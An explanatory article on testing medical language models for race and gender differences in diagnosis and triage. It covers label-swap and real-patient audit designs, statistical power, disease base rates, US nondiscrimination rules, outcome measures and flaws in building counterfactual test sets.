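# Testing medical language models for race and gender differences in diagnosis

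## What a test for demographic bias in diagnosis compares

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, including medical writing, and a trained model can read a description of a patient and suggest a diagnosis. Hospitals have begun to use such models for documentation, triage and decision support. An audit for demographic bias is a planned test of whether a model treats or serves some groups of patients differently from others. Here the groups are defined by race and gender, and the task is diagnosis.

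Every audit of this kind compares two sets of answers, and what can be counted depends on the form of those answers. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score because the model picks one of several options, as in a medical licensing exam, and is right or wrong. Exam questions are also popular with researchers because they are available in large numbers with an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes the FairMedQA test set, which has 4,806 pairs of questions built from 801 clinical stories.

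In practice, a doctor is more likely to type in the history and read a free-text reply, or ask for a ranked list of candidate diagnoses, than to give the model answer options. With free text, a clinician or another model has to decide whether "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" count as the same answer. A ranked list needs a rule on whether the right diagnosis in third place counts as correct, and that rule can hide a bias. If heart disease drops from first place to third when the patient is a woman, an audit that accepts anything in the top five will score both answers as correct. In an emergency department, the output may instead be a triage level, a number for how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The direction of an error then matters, because underestimating the urgency leaves a sick person waiting.

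A model is usually expected to do worse for some patients because of the text it was trained on. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* that text written by people often carries their biases. Pain treatment is a well-measured example of such bias. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of the women and 67% of the men received a painkiller, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. The women also waited longer.

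That disparity is in treatment, not diagnosis, but it shows how a pattern could get from patient care into a model. The charts of those patients pair the same complaint with a weaker response when the patient is a woman. A model trained to predict the next line of such charts gets better at that task by learning the difference. The process would be much the same for diagnosis. If doctors have too often written "anxiety" for women whose chest pain came from the heart, the records label that mistake as the right answer.

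All this is a reason to test, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is biased. Developers also train models to respond carefully when race or sex comes up. This training may remove a learned pattern, or it may only hide the pattern when the prompt states race outright. Omar and colleagues found that 22 of the 24 studies they reviewed reported some demographic bias, but they caution that journals publish fewer studies with negative results. Several of the 24 also had little to do with diagnosis. One looked at recommendation letters, and another looked at the adjectives that Spanish-language models attach to women and men.

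### Changing the label, or comparing real patients

An auditor can run the comparison in two ways. One is a label-swap test, which papers usually call counterfactual. The auditor starts with a case, also called a vignette, which is a clinical story with a known correct answer. The auditor then makes variants of the case that differ only in the patient's demographic description. For example, "a 54-year-old Black man" becomes "a 54-year-old White man", while every symptom, vital sign and test result stays the same. For each case, the auditor compares the model's answers across the variants. Young and Matthews used this test on six stories of acute pain. They wrote each story in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and compared every version with the one about a White man.

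The other design uses unaltered records from real patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. The auditor runs the model on each record and calculates the share of correct answers in each group. The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups' shares, in percentage points. This design takes more data than a label-swap test because the auditor needs enough patients from every group and a reliable diagnosis for each patient.

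A label-swap test isolates the effect of the demographic label. If swapping the label changes the answer more often than rerunning the same prompt does, the label is responsible, because nothing else differed. But the test does not measure whether the model serves a hospital's actual Black patients as well as its White ones. One group's notes may be shorter, or its mix of diseases harder to diagnose, so a model could ignore the label completely and still be wrong more often for that group. Comparing the model's accuracy across real groups would detect such a gap whatever its cause, and therefore cannot identify the cause. The comparison also depends on the recorded diagnoses being correct. Where doctors have tended to miss a disease in one group, a model that spots it is marked wrong for disagreeing with the record.

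### A hospital and its 80% assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic assistant that names the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. The hospital wants to know whether the assistant is equally accurate for Black and White patients, and for women and men. It starts with race and randomly selects the records of 100 Black and 100 White patients. The assistant is right for 83 of the White patients and 77 of the Black patients, an accuracy gap of 6 points. If that gap held for all patients, the assistant would make 600 more wrong diagnoses among 10,000 Black patients than among 10,000 White patients.

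*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) notes that audits estimate unfairness from limited samples, and that published audits often leave out how uncertain those estimates are. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy, over all the patients it could ever see, is exactly 80% in every demographic group. A random sample of 100 patients will contain exactly 80 correct answers only about one time in ten. Usually the count will be a nearby number, such as 77 or 84. This variation is called sampling error, and it occurs even when the test is run correctly.

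The standard error measures the typical size of the scatter. For a share of correct answers, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of patients. With p at 0.8 and n at 100, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the share of correct answers falls within two standard errors of the true share, here between 72% and 88%. Quadrupling the sample to 400 patients would only halve the standard error, to 2 points.

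The gap between two groups includes the sampling error of both. Each group's standard error is 4 points, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of 4² + 4², or about 5.7 points. The hospital's 6-point gap is therefore about one standard error from zero, and gaps of that size often occur by chance between groups the assistant serves equally well.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from about −5 to +17 points. If the hospital repeated the audit many times with fresh patients and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. The hospital's interval is compatible with an assistant that is anywhere from 17 points worse to 5 points better for Black patients.

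The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an observed gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. Here it is 0.29, or 29%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the hospital has a null finding, meaning no statistically significant difference. A p-value of 0.29 does not mean there is a 29% chance that the assistant is fair, because the calculation already assumes that it is.

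A test with a cut-off can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is declaring a fair model unfair. At the 0.05 threshold, this will happen in about one in twenty audits of a perfectly fair model. A Type II error is missing a real difference. Power is the probability of avoiding this second error when a difference of a given size exists, and researchers commonly plan for 80%.

The hospital's power is far below that. With 100 patients in each group, the observed gap has to exceed about 11 points (1.96 times the standard error of 5.7) to be significant. Suppose the true gap is 5 points, with the assistant right for 82.5% of White patients and 77.5% of Black patients. About 14% of such audits will then find a significant gap, and the other 86% will not.

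| True accuracy gap | Null findings with 100 patients per group | Null findings with 1,000 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 5 points | 86% | 20% |
| 10 points | about 57% | under 1% |

The middle column shows that a small test will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. The hospital would see a null result in 95% of audits of a fair assistant and in 86% of audits of one with a 5-point gap. If it had thought the two equally likely beforehand, a null result should raise its estimate of the chance that it has the fair one only slightly, from 50% to about 52%. More than half of audits would miss even a 10-point gap, which would mean one extra wrong diagnosis for every ten Black patients.

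Small tests also mislead when they find a gap. Only an observed gap above 11 points counts as significant, so every audit that correctly detects the 5-point gap reports it at more than twice its true size.

The hospital can compare accuracy for women and men in the same way, using the same 200 patients. Narrower comparisons need more patients for the same precision. If half of the Black patients are women, the hospital estimates the assistant's accuracy for Black women from only 50 people, with a standard error of 5.7 points. The difference between that accuracy and another group's would have a larger standard error.

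Label-swap tests compare two variants of the same story, which removes the noise that comes from some stories being harder than others. Chance still affects the results, because the stories are a sample and a model may give different answers to the same prompt. In the part of their audit that used six stories, Young and Matthews found no significant difference in opioid decisions but could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. They describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none". To support the stronger claim that a model is fair enough, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which starts by setting how large a difference would matter.

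### Who asks for such audits

Hospitals cannot assume that a tool's maker has tested it for bias. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that none came with a bias evaluation. American hospitals also have a legal reason to check for bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which can include both paper flowcharts and language models. The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, sex or the other listed traits as input variables, and then to make reasonable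 efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This wording suits a risk calculator with a box for race better than a language model, which can receive race and sex anywhere in a patient's notes.

Both duties took effect on May 1, 2025. The rule does not prescribe how to meet them, as the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained in a January 2025 letter to hospitals and insurers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. Two of the measures it suggests resemble the two audit designs: testing whether a tool's output varies with the race or sex it registers, and auditing the tool's performance in "real world" scenarios. The letter does not specify how many cases to use or how large a gap would call for action.

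The rule is still in effect, but its enforcement is less certain than it was. In 2025 the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had taken down several online compliance resources and that its enforcement plans had become less clear. That October a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The court did not list Section 92.210 among those provisions, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remain in force. The eCFR text of July 16, 2026 still contains the section in full.

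A week later HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact is unintended harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral, which fairly describes most accuracy gaps. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it judges whether discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services, reads the change as confined to Title VI, which does not cover sex. But Section 1557 takes its racial grounds and some of its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI, and the health-law scholar Rosenbaum (2026) had argued in January that disparate impact was a core feature of Section 1557 as well. It is now hard to say whether an unintended racial gap would by itself breach 92.210, but the duty to look for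 the risk applies either way.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for medical studies of language models, including audits, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Under it, researchers should report the model's name and version, the prompts, and settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which affect how much answers vary between runs. They should say whether they prepared and checked the data in the same way across socio-demographic groups, and discuss fairness and statistical uncertainty when they interpret the results. If they used patient records, they should also report the number of patients in each analysis.

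Studies follow the checklist unevenly. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025), a systematic review, applied it and found that few studies addressed fairness or bias. The checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. No item requires a study to report accuracy for each group or calculate power. The items on sample size apply only to patient data, so they don't cover an audit built on invented stories, and a general remark about small samples would probably satisfy the item on uncertainty. The hospital could complete every applicable item and report no significant difference between its 100 Black and 100 White patients without mentioning that such a test misses a 5-point gap 86 times in 100.

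## Deciding which differences count as bias

A label-swap test works only if the correct answer stays the same after the demographic change, a requirement known as label invariance. A case involving a broken leg meets this requirement, but cases involving some diseases do not. Sickle cell disease, for example, is far more common in people of African descent than in people of northern European descent. A good diagnostician takes that into account, so changing the patient's stated race can change the correct answer.

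*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 standard test sets for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored race and sex could get a perfect score on those 32. The paper also separates descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, which depend on values. An audit of diagnosis involves both. Auditors need to know how much more common a disease is in women, for example, and they also have to decide how much risk of missing a tumor is acceptable.

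### Same findings, different probabilities

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure inside the skull with no identifiable cause such as a tumor or blood clot. It causes headaches and blurred vision and can permanently damage sight. It mainly affects women of childbearing age, especially those with obesity. *A national Swedish case-control study* reports 2.35 new cases a year per 100,000 women aged 18 to 45, compared with 0.32 per 100,000 men of the same age and 0.16 per 100,000 people over 50.

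Bayes' rule combines a disease's base rate, or prior, with how well the findings fit the disease. *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* (Knoche, Guelsoy and colleagues, 2026) gives real base rates for emergency patients in Berlin, 124 of whom had papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve caused by pressure in the skull. The cause was idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) in about 64 women and 16 men, and another condition, such as a tumor, a clot or a build-up of fluid, in 21 women and 23 men. The prior probability of IIH was therefore 75% (64/85) for a woman with papilledema and 41% (16/39) for a man.

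Now suppose that some further finding occurs in 60% of patients with IIH and 30% of patients with other causes, whatever their sex. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(IIH | finding) = P(finding | IIH) × P(IIH) / [P(finding | IIH) × P(IIH) + P(finding | other) × P(other)]

Given the finding, the woman's probability of IIH is 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25), or 86%. The man's is 0.60 × 0.41 / (0.60 × 0.41 + 0.30 × 0.59), or 58%. The finding doubles the odds of IIH for both patients, but before it the woman's probability was 75% and the man's was 41%. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

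The two patients may still need the same care. After the finding, the woman has a 14% chance of a tumor, clot or other identifiable cause, and the man has a 42% chance. If doctors think an urgent brain scan is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 5%, both should get one. In that case, a model would be wrong to treat the woman's scan as less urgent, even if it was right to give the two patients different diagnoses.

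### A reasonable prior and unequal referrals

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this situation with a prompt describing two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots. Seven versions of the prompt described a man and a woman at each of the ages 25, 38 and 65, and a 38-year-old of unstated gender. Three models answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. Each answer had to include a diagnosis and one of three actions: go to the emergency room, make a doctor's appointment, or manage the problem at home. The table gives the share of answers that recommended the emergency room.

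| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, the gap was statistically significant in all three models (p = 0.011 for Gemini, below 0.001 for the others). Average severity scores stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every description, so the models did not rate the women's symptoms as much milder.

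Wong attributes the gap to diagnostic substitution, meaning that the models settled on IIH, a disease associated with young women, and therefore made a less urgent recommendation. Gemini diagnosed IIH in every run for women aged 25 and 38, but in 77% of runs for men aged 25 and 27% for men aged 38. Claude mentioned IIH for all the 25-year-olds, but for the men it also listed a possible mass in 97% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini named a mass or tumor in a third of its answers for 25-year-old men and in none for women of that age. At 65, when IIH is rare, Gemini never diagnosed it and the gap disappeared.

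The explanation fits the main pattern, but the diagnosis does not fully determine the urgency. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers for 25-year-old women but never recommended the emergency room for them. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of runs for 38-year-old women and recommended the emergency room every time. The agreement at age 65 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the models recommended the emergency room for every 65-year-old, so their referral rates could not show a difference.

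Whether the lower urgency was a mistake is a medical question, and Wong did not compare the answers with clinicians' decisions. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. The British consensus guideline, *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (Mollan, Davies and colleagues, 2018), partly supports this, calling for a brain scan within 24 hours for anyone with papilledema, regardless of sex.

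*Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting* (Crum, Kilgore and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for treating the groups differently. Among patients in Minnesota with unexplained papilledema, 40 of the 42 who fitted the typical profile for idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) had the disease, compared with 12 of the other 19. The rest had a dangerous cause, which was about 5% of the first group and 37% of the second. Crum and colleagues concluded that everyone needs a scan, but that it may be less urgent for typical patients whose sight is not at risk.

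Their profile, however, included only female patients aged 15 to 45 who were obese and had no localizing neurological signs, and an eye clinic had already examined these patients. Wong's prompt gave only the age and sex. A model that lowers the urgency for every young woman applies the profile to many patients who may not fit it.

The study also tested only one symptom profile. Thirty runs give a good estimate of how a model responds to that one paragraph, but not of how it responds to chest pain or even other headaches. The three action categories were coarse, too. Many answers counted as "doctor's appointment" for women recommended urgent evaluation, so the difference in care may be smaller than it appears in the table.

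### Race as a diagnostic input

Sex is easier to defend as a diagnostic input than race, partly because of doubts about what race measures. *Bias in medical AI* describes race as a social category and an unreliable proxy for genetic differences, and warns that it may stand in for poverty. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* adds that most racial categories are too broad and do not account for people of mixed background.

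Critics also point to harm that has already happened. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A common formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the adjustment made patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends that clinical tools account for social and environmental influences on health, including structural racism, instead of using race as a proxy for biology.

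The main argument against removing race from a model is that the differences in risk remain. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the concern that less accurate predictions could harm all groups, and minority groups most. For example, in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the three-year rate of cardiovascular events was 35.9% for Black patients and 20.7% for White patients. A model without race would underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. A measure of neighborhood deprivation could replace race, but an area's average may not describe a person who lives there.

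Adding race to a model sometimes does little to improve how well it ranks patients by risk. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* compared versions of a model with and without race. The version with race gave a higher risk to a woman who developed the disease than to one who did not 68.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the version without it. This is consistent with the cardiovascular example, because a model can rank patients just as well without race and still underestimate one group's risk.

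Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that whether a model should use race depends on the decision it informs. They favor including race when doctor and patient both want the most accurate prediction and race carries information that the other variables miss. When a prediction is used to ration something scarce, such as an organ, patients have competing interests and using race raises a fairness problem. Diagnosis is usually the first kind of decision. Triage is closer to rationing, since moving one patient up the queue makes others wait.

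In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in feverish young children. The original used race, which the new version replaced with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. The new version came closer to catching the same share of true infections in Black and non-Black children. It recommended taking urine by catheter from 27 Black children for whom the old version had not, and dropped the recommendation for 7. Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in expected patient outcomes, which they estimated partly from treatment costs, but this does not establish that the two versions lead to the same outcomes.

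A cautious auditor would treat race as irrelevant to the answer unless clinicians can name the disease, state the size of the racial difference and cite the evidence for it.

### Choosing what to count

An auditor also has to choose an outcome, the quantity that the audit compares between groups. Each common choice can overlook something.

| Outcome | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
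| Accuracy gap | Difference in the share of correct answers | Different errors behind equal shares |
| Flip rate | Cases in which the answer changes with the label | Which group is worse off, and which answer was right |
| Rank of the correct diagnosis | Its place on the model's list | Whether the patient gets the right care |
| Missed serious disease | Dangerous conditions that the model fails to name | False alarms |
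| Urgency of care | Triage level or referral | A wrong diagnosis at the right urgency |

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still do much more harm to one of them. The hospital's assistant could be right for 80 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, while its errors included ten missed heart attacks among the women and two among the men. Even if a test has the same error rates in two groups, a positive result can be more likely to be correct in one group than in the other. Paulus and Kent give the example of a test that is right for 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it. If 20 in 100 people have the disease, half of the positive results are correct. If 30 in 100 have it, 63% are correct. When a disease is more common in one group, no imperfect test can equalize both its error rates and how often its positive and negative results are correct, so the auditor has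 to decide which matters more.

Flip rates have a different weakness. They count changes in either direction, so a model can have a high flip rate while barely favoring either gender overall. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited five models on emergency triage, using 9,346 pairs of cases built from the records of a Boston hospital. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and the models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. Nemotron-3-Super gave the two patients in a pair different levels 43.8% of the time, but the shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

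DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman and the man different urgency levels in only 12% of pairs, but in those pairs it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Two other measures looked acceptable for the same model. The shares of women and men rated high-urgency differed by 2.4 percentage points, and at each urgency level the hospital had admitted nearly equal shares of women and men. An auditor could call this model fair or biased depending on the measure. In any such test, the share of pairs with different levels must also exceed the model's variation between reruns to count as an effect of the demographic label.

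The direction of a change matters as much as its frequency, and a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, doesn't show direction. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added single lines of background to children's emergency records. They call any resulting change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes caused by details that should not affect urgency, such as race or insurance. A note that an ambulance crew had called ahead, by contrast, might affect it. With a line saying that the patient needed an interpreter, the model Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 17% of cases and lowered it in 9%. With a line saying that the patient spoke English, it raised the urgency in 5% and lowered it in 14%.

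A useless model can also pass a fairness test if it gives nearly every patient the same answer. When Young and Matthews asked Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent level, and the gap between women and men almost vanished. Aljohani and colleagues guarded against this with a positive control, a change that should alter the answer. Their most stable model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained further on triage cases, changed its answer in about 5% of cases when they added background details, but it raised the urgency in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure.

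Comparing groups by the rank of a diagnosis or by missed disease needs similar care. Gemini listed a possible mass for most of the young women in Wong's study, but none of those women received an emergency referral. An audit of the list alone would have found little wrong. Counting missed serious disease is closer to what patients care about, but a model that suggests cancer to everyone misses no cancers, so the number of false alarms in each group should be reported as well.

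### Whom a model pictures as having a disease

Some researchers give the model a disease and ask it to invent a patient. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. For each of 18 conditions, each model wrote 100 cases for each of 10 versions of the prompt, making 36,000 cases in total. Docking and colleagues then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures, following the method of an earlier GPT-4 study by Zack and colleagues.

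In the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high for o3-mini and 31 points too high for DeepSeek-R1. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also overstated the share of whichever gender was more common among a disease's patients.

The study estimates how often patients with a given disease belong to a particular group. It does not measure diagnostic accuracy, because the models had no patient to diagnose, and a diagnosis requires the probability of the disease given the patient's group and findings.

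The task is also ambiguous because a request for a case leaves open whether the cases should match national statistics. A model might describe the most typical patient every time. If 80% of people with a disease are women, all of its cases would then be women, even if it could recognize the disease in a man. The exaggeration is still a reason to test diagnosis, since a model that relied on the exaggerated shares would underestimate how likely the disease is in the underrepresented group. Docking and colleagues call for research on whether the pattern affects clinical decisions.

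*Hearsay (2026)* comes closer to diagnosis, reporting how models responded when a prompt gave a patient's age, sex and race and asked about a medical image that was not there. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. For missing brain scans, it mostly named multiple sclerosis for young women, meningioma for older women and glioma, another brain tumor, for older men. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in most combinations. The experiment shows which diseases GPT-5.4 associates with each group, but not how much those associations would affect its diagnosis from a real scan.

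### Fixing the choices before the test

Because the outcomes can disagree, an auditor who chooses one after seeing the results can find support for almost any verdict. Auditors should therefore commit in writing to the outcome, the comparison groups and the cases to exclude before they run the model. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews set thresholds in advance, such as treating a flip rate below 5% as chance and one above 15% as systematic bias. They changed one criterion after a pilot because both models tested already met it without any correction for bias, and they reported the change. They had no such plan for their later pain audit, and they label its analyses exploratory.

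The choice of comparison group can change the result. Aljohani and colleagues compared each record that had an added line, such as one stating the patient's race, with a version that had none. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 19% of cases when the line said the patient was Black and in 16% when it said the patient was White, so much of the effect may come from adding any line at all. To learn whether the model treats Black and White patients differently, the auditor has to compare those two versions directly.

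The hardest part is deciding which cases to exclude. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews left 22 cases out of the gender comparison, including prostate and ovarian complaints, because swapping the gender made no medical sense. Excluding every disease that is more common in one group would go too far, because it would remove Wong's headache case, where a reasonable prior may have led to worse care. A better rule is to exclude a case only from the outcomes whose correct answer changes with the race or gender label. The headache case could then stay in a test of urgency even if the auditor dropped it from a test of which diagnosis comes first.

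For its label-swap test, the hospital might choose a correct first diagnosis as its main outcome and missed serious disease as its second. It would plan to compare Black patients with White patients, and women with men. Two clinicians who had not seen the assistant's answers would then review the cases and, for each outcome, mark any in which the patient's race or sex should change the answer.

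## Making test cases by changing the patient's race or gender

A label-swap test requires several versions of the same clinical story. Most auditors take exam questions rather than writing their own stories, then use a program to change the patient's description, which produces an augmented dataset. Changing the words is easier than establishing that the original answer is still correct for the new patient.

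### From 1,272 exam questions to 3,387 variants

MedQA is a public collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Ahmed and Sadka (2026), in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, turned 1,272 of its questions into a test set called MedQA-Demog. Their program handles the questions one at a time:

1. It searches for the phrase "year-old" and skips any question without it, since such a question probably describes no patient. This removed 143 questions and left 1,129.
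2. It reads the patient's age from the number before the phrase, and the gender from words such as "he" and "she".
3. It writes a gender variant by swapping "man" with "woman", "his" with "her", and so on.
4. It writes a race variant by inserting "African American", "Hispanic", "Asian" or "Caucasian", moving to the next descriptor with each question.
5. It writes an age variant by adding 20 years to patients under 18, 25 years to those aged 18 to 39 and 15 years to those aged 40 to 64, and by taking 15 years off anyone older.
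6. It saves the original and the three variants with the original answer key.

Each of the 1,129 questions has three variants, for a total of 3,387. The table shows the rules applied to a MedQA question that *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reprints. A patient with bladder cancer notices ringing in one ear a week after starting chemotherapy, and the question asks how the drug that caused the ringing attacks the cancer. The answer is that it cross-links DNA.

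| Version | Patient | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67-year-old man | Ringing in his ear |
| Gender variant | 67-year-old woman | Ringing in her ear |
| Race variant | 67-year-old African American man | Ringing in his ear |
| Age variant | 52-year-old man | Ringing in his ear |

The correct answer is the same in all four versions because the drug works the same way in all four patients. The question is also a weak test of diagnosis because its first line names the cancer. An auditor studying diagnosis would have to select the questions that require one.

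The rules also limit which comparisons the finished set allows. Each question gets only one of the four race descriptors, so about 282 questions have a Black variant and a different 282 have a White one. Ahmed and Sadka pooled all the race variants and compared them with the originals. That comparison shows whether mentioning a race changes accuracy, but it can't show whether the model does worse for one race than for another.

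A less obvious problem is that the gender comparison can hide a real gap. The program turns men into women and women into men, and the audit then compares all the originals with all the swapped versions. If half of the original patients are men, and a model is right for 85% of men and 75% of women, it will score 80% on both sets, and the 10-point gap won't appear in the results. Comparing all the versions that describe men with all the versions that describe women, whether original or swapped, would show the gap.

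### What a copied answer key proves

Ahmed and Sadka checked whether each MedQA-Demog variant had the same answer marked correct as its original, and they report 100% label invariance. The program copies each answer key unchanged, so this check could hardly fail and would pass even a question about a pregnant man.

Such questions could well occur, because MedQA covers obstetrics and gynecology and the published procedure has no step for removing cases that depend on the patient's sex or age. The cases below are invented, but the program's rules would produce each edit.

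| Original patient | After the edit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 29, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and protein in her urine | Man of 29 | The correct answer, preeclampsia, occurs only in pregnancy and soon after birth |
| Man of 72 with a weak urine stream and an enlarged prostate | Woman of 72 | She has no prostate to enlarge |
| Man of 45 with fatigue and a hemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL | Woman of 45 | The value is low for a man but normal for a woman, so anemia no longer explains the fatigue |
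| Girl of 2 with a barking cough and noisy breathing | Woman of 22 | Croup is an illness of small children, so an adult needs another explanation |

A search for words like "pregnant" and "prostate" would catch the first two. The other two read like ordinary cases, and only someone who knows the medicine would notice the problem. Age edits are especially error-prone because many numbers in a case depend on age. A heart rate of 120 is normal in a two-year-old and fast in a 22-year-old, but the program changes the age without changing the heart rate. The rule would also turn a 28-year-old woman with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), the headache disease discussed above, into a 53-year-old, an age at which IIH is rare.

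Ahmed and Sadka say they treat age, race and gender as "non-diagnostic control variables". This is a scoring decision, and it doesn't make the original answer right for the new patient. They also report that manual validation found the meaning and correct answer unchanged in more than 95% of the variants, but their validation section describes only automated checks and random sampling.

Even a 5% failure rate, or about 170 of the 3,387 variants, would matter. Suppose a model answers 80% of the original cases correctly and reasons equally well about the changed patients. In the 5% of variants where the old answer key is now wrong, the key marks the model's medically correct answers as mistakes. Its score falls by 5% of 80, from 80% to 76%, and the audit shows a 4-point gap even though the model made no additional mistakes. In MedQA-Demog, the age variants had the lowest accuracy of the three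 kinds, and broken keys may be part of the reason. Broken keys can also raise a model's score, because a model that ignored the patient's sex altogether would keep giving the old answer and be marked correct.

Even if clinicians check a random sample of 100 variants and find nothing wrong, 3% of all the variants could still be broken. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no broken variants about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In MedQA-Demog, 3% is about 100 variants.

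### Removing unsuitable cases first

Other teams screen the questions before editing them. In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge whether changing the patient's gender or ethnicity would affect the clinical outcome in each of 1,273 MedQA questions. They kept 671 questions for the gender test and 665 for the ethnicity test. The filter rejected nearly half the questions for each test, while the "year-old" rule in MedQA-Demog rejected 11% of a similar set, for a different reason. GPT-4 may have rejected too many, but the difference suggests that hundreds of the MedQA-Demog questions should be reviewed.

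Using a language model as the filter has a weakness here, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were also among the models that Rawat and colleagues tested. A gap in what these models know about sex differences could affect both the choice of questions and the answers. The team included no medical professionals, and they acknowledge that some unsuitable questions may have remained.

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, started with harder cases. They collected 1,734 real cases from a series in the medical journal JAMA, each with a description of about 250 words, a question and four possible answers. They used rules to exclude cases about pregnancy or women's health and cases that already stated an ethnicity. They then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of each remaining case, and added Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and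 White backgrounds.

This design provides a common baseline, which a one-way swap does not. With GPT-4o, for example, accuracy was 2.3 points lower for Black patients than for patients of unstated ethnicity, and 1.9 points higher for White patients. No health professional reviewed these cases either, which the paper lists as a limitation.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 medical questions and changed only the pronouns, to "he", "she" or "they". Board-certified physicians had marked the decisive findings in each question, and the team also made versions with one of those findings deleted. This produced about 23,000 items for each pronoun, or 69,000 in total.

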